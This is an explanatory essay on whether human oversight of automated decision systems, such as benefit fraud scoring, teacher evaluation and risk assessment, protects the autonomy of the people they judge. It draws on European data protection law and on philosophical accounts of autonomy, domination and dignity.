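# Does human oversight of automated decisions protect personal autonomy?

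## Automated decisions and the people who check them

Human oversight of automated decisions is any arrangement that lets a person check and change what a computer system decides about people. Lawmakers, above all in the European Union, require it when agencies and companies use software to decide about benefits, loans, jobs, policing or care. Their practical reasons are that software makes mistakes and that somebody should answer for them. They also make the more ambitious claim that a human check protects the autonomy of the people whose cases the software handles, meaning their ability to govern their own lives by their own values and reasons.

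An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation behind one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit as typical uses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Such a system need not involve artificial intelligence and can simply follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand.

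### From data to a decision

Many of these systems use a formula to turn facts about a person, such as declared income, address history and past payments, into a score that estimates how likely something is, for instance that a borrower will default. In older systems a programmer wrote the formula, while in machine learning a program fits it to past cases. The organisation then picks a threshold, and scores above it lead to a different outcome from scores below it. The organisation cannot set the threshold from the data alone, because the choice depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake would be.

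A benefits agency might use a system that scores every claim for the risk that the claimant is not entitled to the money, and flags high-scoring claims for suspension. A caseworker reviews each flag and either confirms the suspension or lifts the flag. The claimant is the affected person, the person the agency makes a decision about. The agency is the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions. The caseworker is the overseer, who checks the system's outputs. An override is a decision to depart from an output.

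*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes SyRI, a system the Dutch government ran to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It also cites a 2020 European Commission policy paper that used the refusal of social security benefits as its example of an output that should take effect only after human review.

The agency's system can flag a claim that it should have left alone (a false positive) or miss one that it should have flagged (a false negative). Suppose the agency pays 10,000 claims, of which 200 are improper, and the system flags 400: 150 improper claims and 250 proper ones. It has caught three quarters of the improper claims and wrongly flagged fewer than 3 in 100 of the proper ones, but more than six in ten of the people whose claims are sent to the caseworker are entitled to their money. Proper claims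 vastly outnumber improper ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The agency could raise the threshold until the system flags only 150 claims. That might cut the wrong flags to 40, but the system would then miss 90 improper claims instead of 50.

The caseworker sees only the claims the system flags, not the ones it misses, so this kind of review can correct only false positives. Those errors may matter most to claimants, since a wrong suspension can cost a family its rent, while a missed claim costs the agency money. If the system instead picked out households for extra help, the people it harmed would be the ones it passed over, and a caseworker who checked only flags would not see their cases. Caseworkers also make mistakes, leaving wrong flags in place and lifting right ones.

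A flag can also affect someone before anyone reviews it. Lazcoz and de Hert note that, in its 2020 SyRI ruling, the Hague District Court treated submitting a risk report about a person and entering it in a register as having a significant effect on that person's private life.

### How oversight came to be tied to freedom

The legal worry is much older than the current technology. France passed its data protection law on 6 January 1978, and it came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) of the CNIL, the authority that the law created. The law's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties.

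Under Article 2, a court decision that involves judging a person's conduct may not rest even partly on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same sort, such as one made by a benefits official, may rest on such processing as long as it is not the only basis.

The restriction in Article 2 depends mostly on the French word *seul* ("sole"), which later European law adopted. The article prohibits automated processing as the sole basis for a decision, but the legislators did not specify how much else the decision had to rest on. It does not mention a human being, so the reader has to infer that a person will supply the rest. Article 3 addresses the affected person more directly. It gives everyone the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning used in automated processing when the results are used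 against them. The law would thus have limited what the agency could do and given a claimant a way to challenge the agency herself.

A German dispute about a census produced a richer account of the freedom at stake. A 1982 act required residents to answer questions about their work, housing, religion and main source of income. It also allowed officials to compare some of the answers with the civil registers and to pass individual data, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the survey itself, subject to further safeguards, but struck down the register comparison and most of the provisions for passing data on.

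The judges argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them will start to adjust their behaviour. Computers can keep facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with facts from other sources into a nearly complete profile, and the person has too little control over whether the profile is accurate or who uses it. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends an assembly, for example, may stay away. Self-determination requires that people be free to decide what to do and then to do it, so anyone who holds back for fear of being recorded has lost some of it. The judges added that this also harms democracy, which depends on citizens taking part.

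The court derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", the authority to decide, in principle, about the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. The right gives way to an overriding public interest if the restriction is proportionate and has a clear basis in statute. The court also required clear conditions on the processing of data collected for statistics, so that processing would not reduce the individual to "a mere information object".

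The judges called for limits on what data could be used for, notification, deletion and independent data protection officers, all of which govern what happens to data. None of these requires an official to review a score before a decision is made, so the judgment is not an early argument for human review. Such an official also could not easily restore the freedom that the court described. A claimant might stop sending money to her sister abroad because she fears that the transfers will raise her score, and a caseworker who later reads her file with great care would not undo that change in how she lives.

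The French limit on profiles became European law in 1995. Article 15(1) of the EU's Data Protection Directive gave every person a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects if they were "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) traces the provision to the French articles and reports that very few countries had anything like it before the directive.

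The European Commission, which proposed the directive, justified the idea first by its effect on the person being judged and later by its effect on the official who decides. In 1990, it argued that powerful institutions take away a person's capacity to influence the institutions' decisions if they decide solely on the basis of a "data shadow", the profile that stands in for the person. In its amended proposal of 1992, quoted by Bygrave, it said that the machine's result "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

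If officials defer to machines, as the Commission's second worry suggests, a rule that merely involves an official will not achieve much. The caseworker in the benefits office is exactly the sort of person the Commission was describing. Bygrave's reading of "solely" partly addresses this problem. On that reading, a decision that formally comes from a person still counts as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the system's result before it became a decision. The claimant could therefore still invoke her right if the caseworker confirmed flags without reading them.

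The right was weaker than it sounds. Member States only had to let people invoke it, so fully automated decisions could continue until someone objected. On Bygrave's account, even a successful objection only required the deployer to review its criteria critically, not to change them. Lazcoz and de Hert say that authorities rarely enforced the provision, lawyers understood it poorly and deployers could easily get around it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current data protection law, replaced it.

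Lazcoz and de Hert nevertheless find an argument about freedom in the Commission's drafts. On their reading, a person's dignity lies in being able to influence the decision, and human intervention by the deployer is a precondition for human control by the affected person. This is plausible, since a claimant who wants to explain that her odd-looking income came from selling a car needs someone at the agency who can understand the explanation and act on it. But a caseworker's involvement doesn't give her any influence if the caseworker has no time to listen or no authority to lift the flag.

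By 2019 the link between oversight and autonomy had become a stated principle. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April of that year, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The Commission had set the group up as an independent body (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group put oversight under respect for autonomy, though one might expect to find a check for errors under prevention of harm.

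The reasoning starts from self-determination, which means having an effective say over the matters that shape one's life. The group wrote that people who interact with AI systems must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves", and human oversight of how the systems work is supposed to follow from that. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, which discusses decisions that draw on data about people's mental health, cites the group's sentence as the reason those people should be able to request a human review afterwards. The EU's AI Act makes the same link in a recital that In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* quotes.

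Whose autonomy does oversight protect? The group's sentence is about people who interact with AI systems, and its oversight requirement, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, refers to "the user's agency". In the benefits office, the user is the caseworker. The claimant may never use the system, and the EDPS points out that people do not always know that such a system is making decisions about them.

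The group evidently meant to cover the claimant as well. Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, an adaptation of the guidelines, includes the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and calls it key to user autonomy. In a benefits case, that right belongs to the claimant. But using one word for both people can obscure the fact that protecting the caseworker's discretion may not protect the claimant's freedom. A caseworker with complete discretion could treat her arbitrarily. *Human Agency and Oversight* also says that oversight helps to ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy. This is an empirical claim and could be false.

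### Two separate questions

A reasonable person could deny, as a matter of principle, that a person's freedom requires a human check on the decisions software makes about her. Perhaps a claimant is free enough if the rules are public, the system is accurate and she can get a mistake corrected quickly. It is a separate question whether the checks that agencies and companies have set up deliver the freedom that lawmakers cite to justify them. That depends on what caseworkers notice, what they are allowed to change and how many files they have to clear in a day.

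Whether freedom requires a human check and whether real checks work are separate questions. If freedom requires a check but the real ones fail, claimants have a formal protection that does not work. If the checks work but freedom does not require them, the caseworker is there to catch errors, and the agency could do without one once the software made fewer errors alone than the two make together. The EDPS warns that adding a human does not in itself lead to better outcomes, and that deployers should not use one to deflect accountability. But a claimant might care about having a human look at her case even where it would not change the outcome, and whether she has good reason to depends on what autonomy is.

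## What autonomy means for a person judged by a machine

Philosophers use "autonomy" in several senses, all of them versions of self-government, and a machine's decision can damage a person's autonomy in one sense but not in another.

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021), uses distinctions drawn by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Autonomy as a capacity is the ability to weigh facts and reasons and decide based on them. Almost every adult has this capacity, and a hostage keeps it. But she cannot exercise her autonomy, because that also requires circumstances in which she can act on her decisions. Autonomy as a right is a person's claim on others to recognise that she can govern herself and to leave certain decisions to her.

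When a benefits agency refuses a claim, the claimant can still reason as well as before, so her capacity for autonomy is unchanged. The refusal may limit what she can do, and it may or may not violate her right to autonomy. A flood that cuts off her street also limits what she can do, but it violates nobody's right. An official who takes over her bank account because he thinks she is too foolish to manage it violates her right, even if he looks after the money well.

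*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) explains why the right to respect for one's autonomy has to rest on the capacity for autonomy. If only people who actually lead autonomous lives had this right, someone whose upbringing had stopped her from ever leading one would have no grounds for complaint. The paper also separates autonomy from the resources it depends on, such as money, legal protection and information. A person who is refused a benefit lacks a resource, but this does not by itself mean that anyone has disrespected her.

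Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy depends only on a person's mind. Rubel and colleagues use John Christman's theory as their example of a psychological account. For Christman, an autonomous person is competent, meaning she can reflect on her values and act on them. She is also authentic, meaning she would not feel alienated from those values if she thought hard about them and how she came by them. Marina Oshana argues that personal autonomy also requires actual power over one's affairs. She imagines a wife who gladly chooses a life of deference, with no say in money or major decisions and no skills that would let her leave. The wife meets Christman's conditions, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous.

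Oshana's account fits automated decisions better, because a refusal letter seldom changes anybody's values but often changes what they can do. Under one of her conditions, a person who depends on the state for money is not autonomous if the state can cut her off arbitrarily or attach improper requirements. This condition applies directly to the benefits office. But the psychological account covers a case that Oshana's could miss. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee who keeps missing out on promotion and comes to think she never wanted it. A claimant who expects a system to refuse her could talk herself out of wanting a training course in the same way.

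Self-determination, the effective say over one's life that lawmakers appeal to, includes a say over what others do with facts about oneself. The German census judges used the word in this broader sense, while Laitinen and Sahlgren use it as a synonym for autonomy. Someone can run her household as she likes and still have no say over the profile an agency keeps on her.

### Interference and domination

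The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only if something stops her from doing what she wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. On Berlin's own account, freedom as non-interference, a person is free only if other people leave all of her options open, including the ones she doesn't want.

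Pettit thinks this still demands too little. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through does so only because he lets her. Pettit calls this domination. A person is dominated when she is subject to a power that can interfere with her choices and that she cannot check, whether or not it interferes. A slave with a kindly master is in this position, and so is an employee whose pleasant boss can fire her at will.

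Rubel and colleagues illustrate the idea with policing. From 2004 through 2012, police in New York City stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times, and only about 12% of the stops led to an arrest or a summons. A single stop might take a few minutes, but residents, especially Black and Hispanic ones, had to live knowing that an officer could stop them on any day for next to no reason. An agency that rescores every claim every night has similar power over claimants.

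People cannot approve every decision the state makes about them, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" to distinguish being dominated from being disappointed. Those who lose out from a law should have reason to blame bad luck, not a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests. They have that reason if they share equally in controlling the lawmakers, partly through the power to challenge them in the courts, the media and the streets. Pettit devised the test for laws, but it also applies to a benefits refusal. The claimant can call the refusal tough luck if the rules are public and bind everyone, and if she can make the agency defend its decision.

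In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) applies Pettit's idea to automated systems in healthcare and public administration, which people cannot realistically opt out of. Maas argues that developers and deployers dominate the people their systems affect because they hold the power to decide, opaque technology makes it hard to hold them accountable, and social structures weaken everyone else's ability to object. Affected people could be free without making each decision themselves. Maas compares the control they need to that of a rider who lets the horse run while it heads the right way but can turn it when it doesn't.

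A program has no whims, so it is not obvious that it dominates anyone. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on republican liberty and AI, reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithmic government could reduce domination, partly because it removes officials' discretion in applying the law. *Reconstructing republican freedom* (2013), by contrast, argues that modern domination works through routine and systemic control, which Pettit's focus on arbitrary interference is ill suited to capture. Both arguments need to account for the people who chose the program's threshold and can change it. They keep their discretion when the caseworker loses hers, and the claimant's freedom depends on whether anyone can check them.

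### Three people with autonomy to lose

A system can also affect the autonomy of people other than the claimant. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, observe that most research concerns people subject to decisions, such as job candidates. They focus on the professionals who make decisions with a system's help, and on their autonomy within their field of skill. A doctor has this kind of autonomy if she can make informed judgements about her patients and her professional values are her own. At a minimum, she must be able to notice when those values shift.

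One example is NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It uses the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who prescribes more than the system recommends counts as an overprescriber and may lose her licence or even face prosecution. She loses the freedom to use her professional judgement, and her patient may go without pain relief. If she regained that freedom, she could consider that some of the painkillers were for a pet, but she could also act on a prejudice.

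Some users take a system's advice about their own lives, for instance by choosing a pension because an app ranks it first. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, distinguish forced over-reliance, where people must use a system to avoid exclusion, from passive over-reliance, where they trust it too much or do not make the effort to check. If the output replaces the user's own choice, they call this heteronomy, or rule by something other than oneself. Users may not notice this happening. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it.

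Some of these losses are harmless. Buijsman and colleagues mention a coder who becomes worse at writing code unaided but writes better code with an assistant. A user can also often ignore the advice or delete the app, while a claimant cannot opt out of a refusal.

### What the fired teachers could not endorse

*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, part of a book by Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), explains how a person's ability to govern herself can give her a complaint against a decision that was somebody else's to make. It assumes that people can decide for themselves what is valuable, and that they can live by fair terms of cooperation if others do too. Respecting people therefore means treating them only in ways they could accept, either because the treatment fits their own values or because it belongs to a fair social arrangement. Under the resulting "Reasonable Endorsement Test", an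 action is permissible only if it accords with principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person cannot reasonably reject an arrangement merely because it burdens her if the alternatives would burden others at least as much.

Their main example is IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington, DC adopted to find and remove ineffective teachers, as part of a school reform begun in 2007. The district fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a value-added model, which tries to isolate a teacher's contribution to her pupils' results in annual standardised tests. This is hard to do. According to the American Statistical Association, studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers, and rankings from such models are unstable. Hunger, illness and homelessness also affect how children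 do in tests, and in the city's poorest ward 88% of pupils came from low-income families.

The firings harmed the teachers, but that alone does not make them wrong, since a school can justifiably fire a bad teacher. Rubel and colleagues give four reasons why teachers could not reasonably endorse IMPACT:

- **Reliability.** The scores did not accurately track good teaching. Evaluators who watched Alyson Perschke's lessons wanted to film her as a model for others, yet her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.
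- **Responsibility.** Teachers paid for things outside their control. A teacher whose pupils do badly because the classroom has no air conditioning should not share the fate of one who taught the wrong material.
- **Stakes.** A low score could end a career. Teachers might well accept the same flawed score as private feedback.
- **Relative burden.** The system plausibly hit teachers from underrepresented groups hardest, because they tended to work in the poorest wards.

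On this account, the wrong lies in the system, whatever the outcome. If the district fired a teacher because of her IMPACT score, it wronged her even if she taught very badly and any sensible system would have flagged her. This is a strong claim, but it helps explain why people object to a bad procedure even when they would have lost under a good one.

The complaint is less clearly about autonomy. Rubel and colleagues accept that such systems do not directly limit people's choices by coercion, deception or manipulation, and do not obviously undermine their independence. They appeal to autonomy only as the basis of a right. Much of the list could also be described as concerns about fairness, and they agree that a system everyone could reasonably endorse would be fair. They do not start from fairness because people mean incompatible things by it.

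A simplified version of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows how a program can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another. Suppose that it labels 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 White defendants as high-risk, and that 80% of those labeled in each group go on to reoffend. The label is then equally reliable for both groups. But 40 of the 300 Black defendants, about 13%, are labeled high-risk and do not reoffend, compared with 10 of the 150 White defendants, about 7%.

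Rubel and colleagues add that a program might be unobjectionable if it mislabelled everyone at the higher rate, in a place where the police did not discriminate. Black defendants there would be no less likely to be mislabelled, so their original complaint must have been about how they fared compared with other people, which fairness describes better than self-government does.

The test also does not require a human decision-maker, so a fully automated system could pass it by being accurate enough for the stakes. A panel of head teachers who fired people based on their value-added scores would fail it.

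Another argument is that people judged by a machine have a claim to information, and it draws on two background checks. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job because a company called ChoicePoint had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who had faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint said it could not alter its sources, and Taylor later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. In the other case, Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son to move into her apartment. He had no convictions, but the manager refused because a screening product reported a disqualifying criminal record without saying what it was.

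Taylor needed to know how the checks worked so that she could correct them. Her practical agency was at stake, which Rubel and colleagues define as the ability to act on one's plans and values. Arroyo had a claim to an explanation even once it was too late to act on one, because people also have an interest in understanding what has happened to them, which Rubel and colleagues call cognitive agency. Weightier considerations can override either claim, but both get stronger as the stakes rise. Rubel and colleagues also argue that people have a claim to correct false information used in important decisions.

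### Four decisions about one claimant

Suppose software alone decides a claimant's application for a heating grant. It correctly refuses her because her income is €90 a month over the limit, and the letter gives this reason and explains how to appeal. She has lost very little autonomy on any of these accounts. She keeps all the options she had before she applied, so Berlin would find no interference. If the agency had stopped a grant she was already receiving, he would count that as interference, justified or not. The public rule and the appeal check the agency's power over her, and she could reasonably endorse a reliable system that applies an income limit. If the limit is too low, her complaint is against the people who set it. She may still feel that a program should not be judging her at all. Dignity, or being treated as more than an object to process, explains that feeling better than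 autonomy does, since she would have no more say if a clerk applied the same limit.

Suppose the letter gives no reasons and says only that her application failed. The refusal is still correct and nothing changes on Berlin's account, yet this is the clearest loss of autonomy among the four cases. She loses practical agency because she cannot tell whether to apply again if her working hours fall, and she cannot make sense of the decision. She is also closer to domination, because she cannot challenge a ground she does not know and the agency could have ignored its own rule without her finding out. Her complaint does not depend on privacy, or on unfairness, since the agency may send everyone the same uninformative letter. A caseworker who checked her file carefully and then approved the same letter would not improve her position.

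In the third case, the software wrongly refuses her because it counts the money from selling her car as wages. She rings the agency, which corrects the record and pays her within two days. Going briefly without money she was due is a small loss in the exercise of her autonomy. She might still reasonably endorse the system, because reliability, as Rubel and colleagues define it, allows for occasional errors. She would have a stronger complaint if the agency refused to correct its errors. Houston's school district refused to correct errors in teachers' scores because a new analysis would cost money and change everyone else's results, and Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse that system.

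For Pettit, who controlled the correction would matter more than how quickly it came. If she could insist on it, she had the kind of control Maas's rider has, but if it depended on the clerk's good mood, she was relying on a kindly master. Her remaining complaint, that the agency got her case wrong, is about accuracy, or about fairness if such mistakes mostly affect people with irregular incomes.

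Finally, suppose that the agency's fraud system scores her claim just below the threshold for suspension and closes the file without her ever hearing of it. Nobody has interfered with her or restricted what she can do, so she has lost no practical agency, but she may have lost some cognitive agency. Rubel and colleagues imagine a privileged young man whose parents hide from him that his advantages came from child labour and other abuses. In their view, the parents limit his cognitive agency, even though his ignorance may not have affected what he can do. The claimant's case is much milder, but she does not know how close she came to losing her income.

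On Pettit's account, whether the agency dominates her depends on what it could have done. If it may score anyone, on any data and at any threshold, and answers to nobody, it dominates her even on nights when the system does not flag her claim. If a statute limits the scoring and a court or regulator can enforce the limits, the agency need not dominate her. She might also object that the agency compiled a profile of her without asking. That is a privacy complaint, which the German judges' right to informational self-determination covers well. A caseworker could not help her with any of this, because the system never flagged her claim.

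## Arguments that freedom requires a human decision-maker

Many lawyers and philosophers think that people are not fully free unless another human takes part in the important decisions about them. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany argues that a right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right, and lists the moral claims lawmakers have made for it, including worries about arbitrary power and dignity. Huq examines similar claims about government decisions in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concludes that none of them justifies such a right.

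Huq also points out that people choose the goal, the data and the threshold of every automated system, so every system would satisfy a right to some human involvement. Defenders of the right must therefore want a person to exercise judgement after the system has classified somebody. They have at least five reasons for wanting this, and each requires something different of the caseworker.

### Dignity

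1. Respecting someone's autonomy means treating her as a person with reasons of her own, and never merely as an object to process.
2. Only someone who can recognise her as a person can treat her as one.
3. Software cannot recognise anyone as a person.
4. So when software alone decides an important matter about her, the decision fails to respect her autonomy.

The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio find it in the GDPR, which they read as placing human dignity above machines and economic efficiency. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) concludes that society should not leave decisions about credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice or access to essential services entirely to automated systems.

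Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, makes a more careful version of the argument when discussing proposals to replace judges with AI. He thinks the rule of law mainly serves people's capacity for autonomy. People can plan around the law only if it is clear and stable and officials actually apply it. He then asks whether a decision-maker must have the capacity for autonomy herself to respect it fully in others.

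Tasioulas points out that how someone reaches a decision can matter, apart from what she decides. A person choosing a life partner has reason to make her own choice, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better. This is true, but it shows only that she has an interest in making decisions that are hers to make. Someone who applies for a heating grant was never entitled to decide whether she gets it, and it is less obvious why she should mind whether a person or a machine decides.

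Huq doubts that people get more respect from officials than from machines. An official is a powerful stranger who may pick over a claimant's failings in public and rank her within minutes, perhaps out of dislike. Some people might well prefer a machine that has no opinion of them. Huq mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that an automated system might similarly spare people on welfare some of the stigma.

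A defender can answer that feeling comfortable is different from being respected. If a clerk sneers at the claimant, she may prefer a web form next time, but she still has a complaint against the clerk, who could and should have treated her properly, whereas a web form has no such duty. This seems right, but then the argument supports only a caseworker who pays attention. Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One rushes between slaves, prescribing without listening or explaining, and the other talks to free patients about their illness and treats them only once they agree. Both doctors are human, but a caseworker who confirms flags without reading the files resembles the slaves' doctor, and the claimant would lose no respect if software replaced that caseworker.

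Another objection is that people can respect or disrespect the claimant through the rules they write. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked aircraft in some circumstances. Huq reports that the court did so because the law treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights, even though human officials would have given the order. By the same reasoning, people who set a fair income limit, publish it and let claimants challenge mistakes may have shown the claimant all the respect she is due, even if a program does the calculation. To answer this objection, defenders of a human decision-maker need to explain why respect shown through a general rule is not enough.

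### Individual judgement

One explanation is that general rules do not fit everyone.

1. A person who governs her own life has a claim that important decisions about her should depend on her own conduct and circumstances.
2. They depend on these only if somebody assesses her case on its own merits, without inferring the answer from other people's cases.
3. Software works from rules that somebody wrote in advance or from patterns in other people's cases. Only human judgement can assess a case on its own merits.
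4. So important decisions about her require human judgement.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits. Binns distinguishes this from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination, and these aims can conflict. For example, a caseworker might consider two flagged claimants individually and clear only the one who explains herself well, even though the facts of their cases are the same. She would then have treated them inconsistently. Binns accepts that applying human judgement unevenly can create inequities.

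*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) explains why some people will always need individual attention. Many rules could be drawn from the same context, and each misjudges different people. Decision-makers usually can't identify these people beforehand, since if they could, they would correct the rule. Some people are therefore exceptions through no fault of their own, and the paper argues that they have a right to be exceptions.

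Writers on criminal justice rely on this argument most. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice because their authority comes from facts about populations. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that making COMPAS and similar tools fairer or more accurate would not solve the problem. On the view of punishment Sabera relies on, a court may punish people only as much as they deserve, and a forecast about someone's future cannot show what that person deserves.

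However, officials also generalise. A caseworker may doubt a claimant's story about selling a car because earlier claimants who told her the same story were lying. Huq points out that software can use facts about the individual as well as facts about groups, and that an official may not use individual facts at all. For example, software could check the vehicle register to see whether the car had changed hands, while the official relies on a hunch.

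Officials who do use their own judgement can also reach very different decisions. Tasioulas cites a study of the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Because the assignment was random, differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is not arbitrary if there are good reasons to do so and the official reliably follows them. He is right about what good judgement would be, but the asylum figures give little reason to assume that officials have it.

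Some rules also leave nothing to individual judgement. If the speed limit is 50 miles per hour, Huq says, new facts about the driver are irrelevant, and the same is true of many benefits rules. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, notes that many government systems for calculating benefits just encode fixed legal requirements and leave no room for machine learning. A caseworker who gave a heating grant to a claimant over the income limit because she seemed deserving would be breaking the rule. But even when the rule is rigid, somebody still has to decide whether the money from the car was income, and an unusual case can make that hard to decide.

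Huq does think evidence about the individual matters in one case, when people are punished for past acts. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If the screen was in fact another colour, chance would explain the owner's mistake, but the friend's might mean something was wrong with her eyesight. Huq thinks odds are good enough for predictions, but that punishing people on the basis of odds would not deter anyone, since the odds against a person would be the same whatever she did.

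He adds that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no grounds for complaint. This overlooks the individual's strong interest in having her choices affect what happens to her. If an agency suspends a claimant for fraud because people like her often commit it, she could not have kept her benefit by being honest. That interest is perhaps the best link between individual judgement and autonomy, and it applies to the benefits office because an accusation of fraud is about what the claimant has done. But protecting it requires evidence about her in particular, and a program that checked her pay records might supply that evidence better than a caseworker relying on experience.

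The claim that only humans can judge cases individually was also easier to accept when Binns made it. A current language model can identify a car sale in a claimant's letter and relate it to the flag, even if nobody anticipated car sales when setting up the system. Defenders of the claim can still argue that identifying a fact is different from judging fairly how much it should count. But a few years ago they could point out that the form had no box for a car sale, and now they have to explain what the software lacks.

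### Answerability

A claimant who has lost her benefit may want someone at the agency to tell her why and listen to her reply.

1. A person who lives under someone else's authority keeps a say in her own life only if somebody owes her reasons for important decisions about her and has to hear hers.
2. Only someone who can understand reasons, change course because of them and take the blame for a bad decision can owe her this.
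3. Software can do at most some of these things, and it cannot take the blame.
4. So a human being must answer to her for these decisions.

Bygrave argues that machine processes should be explicable because people have an interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings. Bygrave calls this interest "cognitive sovereignty", and it is close to what Rubel and colleagues call cognitive agency. A second argument concerns blame. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, mostly favour automating government decisions, but they think that automation may destroy something valuable in the relationship between officials and citizens. A claimant can judge the official who judges her. She can resent or reproach him, and he may feel it and reconsider. Sparks and Jayaram draw a comparison with a marriage in which the partners share every decision equally but never blame or resent each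 other, which would be fair but lack something essential.

Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much weight to give this because, they say, society isn't like a marriage. A claimant can criticise a program even if resenting it makes no sense, and that may be enough.

Another problem is that a program's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Tasioulas discusses the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions as persuasive as those of human judges. Volokh says we should "consider the output, not the method". Such a system could make decisions that conform to the law without being guided by legal rules. A claimant might then refute every reason in her refusal letter and find that the decision never rested on any of them.

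Huq replies that human minds are opaque too, and that most defendants find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. The state often acts without giving reasons, for instance when a higher court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. If a claimant wants to know how a complex model reached its result, she may learn more from another program than from a caseworker.

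Officials often fail to give reasons, but that does not show that they owe none, especially when they take away somebody's income. The designers' reasons concern claimants in general, while the claimant wants to know why the money from her car was counted. Sparks and Jayaram add that the further the designers are from a decision, the more easily they can claim that they could not have foreseen it. But Huq's point about explanation is strong. If the claimant only wants to understand the decision, a program that explains it well might serve her better than a busy official.

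The strongest argument for a human decision-maker is that a program cannot take responsibility. But the human doesn't have to make the decision to be responsible for it. An official who hears the claimant's complaint afterwards, and has the power to reverse the result, can answer to her for it. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, which Shany quotes, comes close to this idea. It protects people from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It also makes little sense to blame a caseworker who approves every flag because the rules give her no choice. Sparks and Jayaram describe the familiar frustration of dealing with a bureaucrat who was only following the rules.

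### Non-domination

The claimant might be less interested in talking to the agency than in having somebody restrain it.

1. A person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere in her life and she cannot check that power.
2. Automation lets a deployer interfere in many lives at once, at little cost and without many people's cooperation.
3. An overseer who can refuse to carry out a decision restrains that power.
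4. So human oversight makes affected people freer.

Huq agrees that automation makes power easier to use and that a human role slows it down. He says that if keeping a person in control of armed drones led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, the state might plausibly have an obligation to do so. But slowing the state down is good only if it was doing too much, and the same caseworkers who slow down suspensions may also slow down payments.

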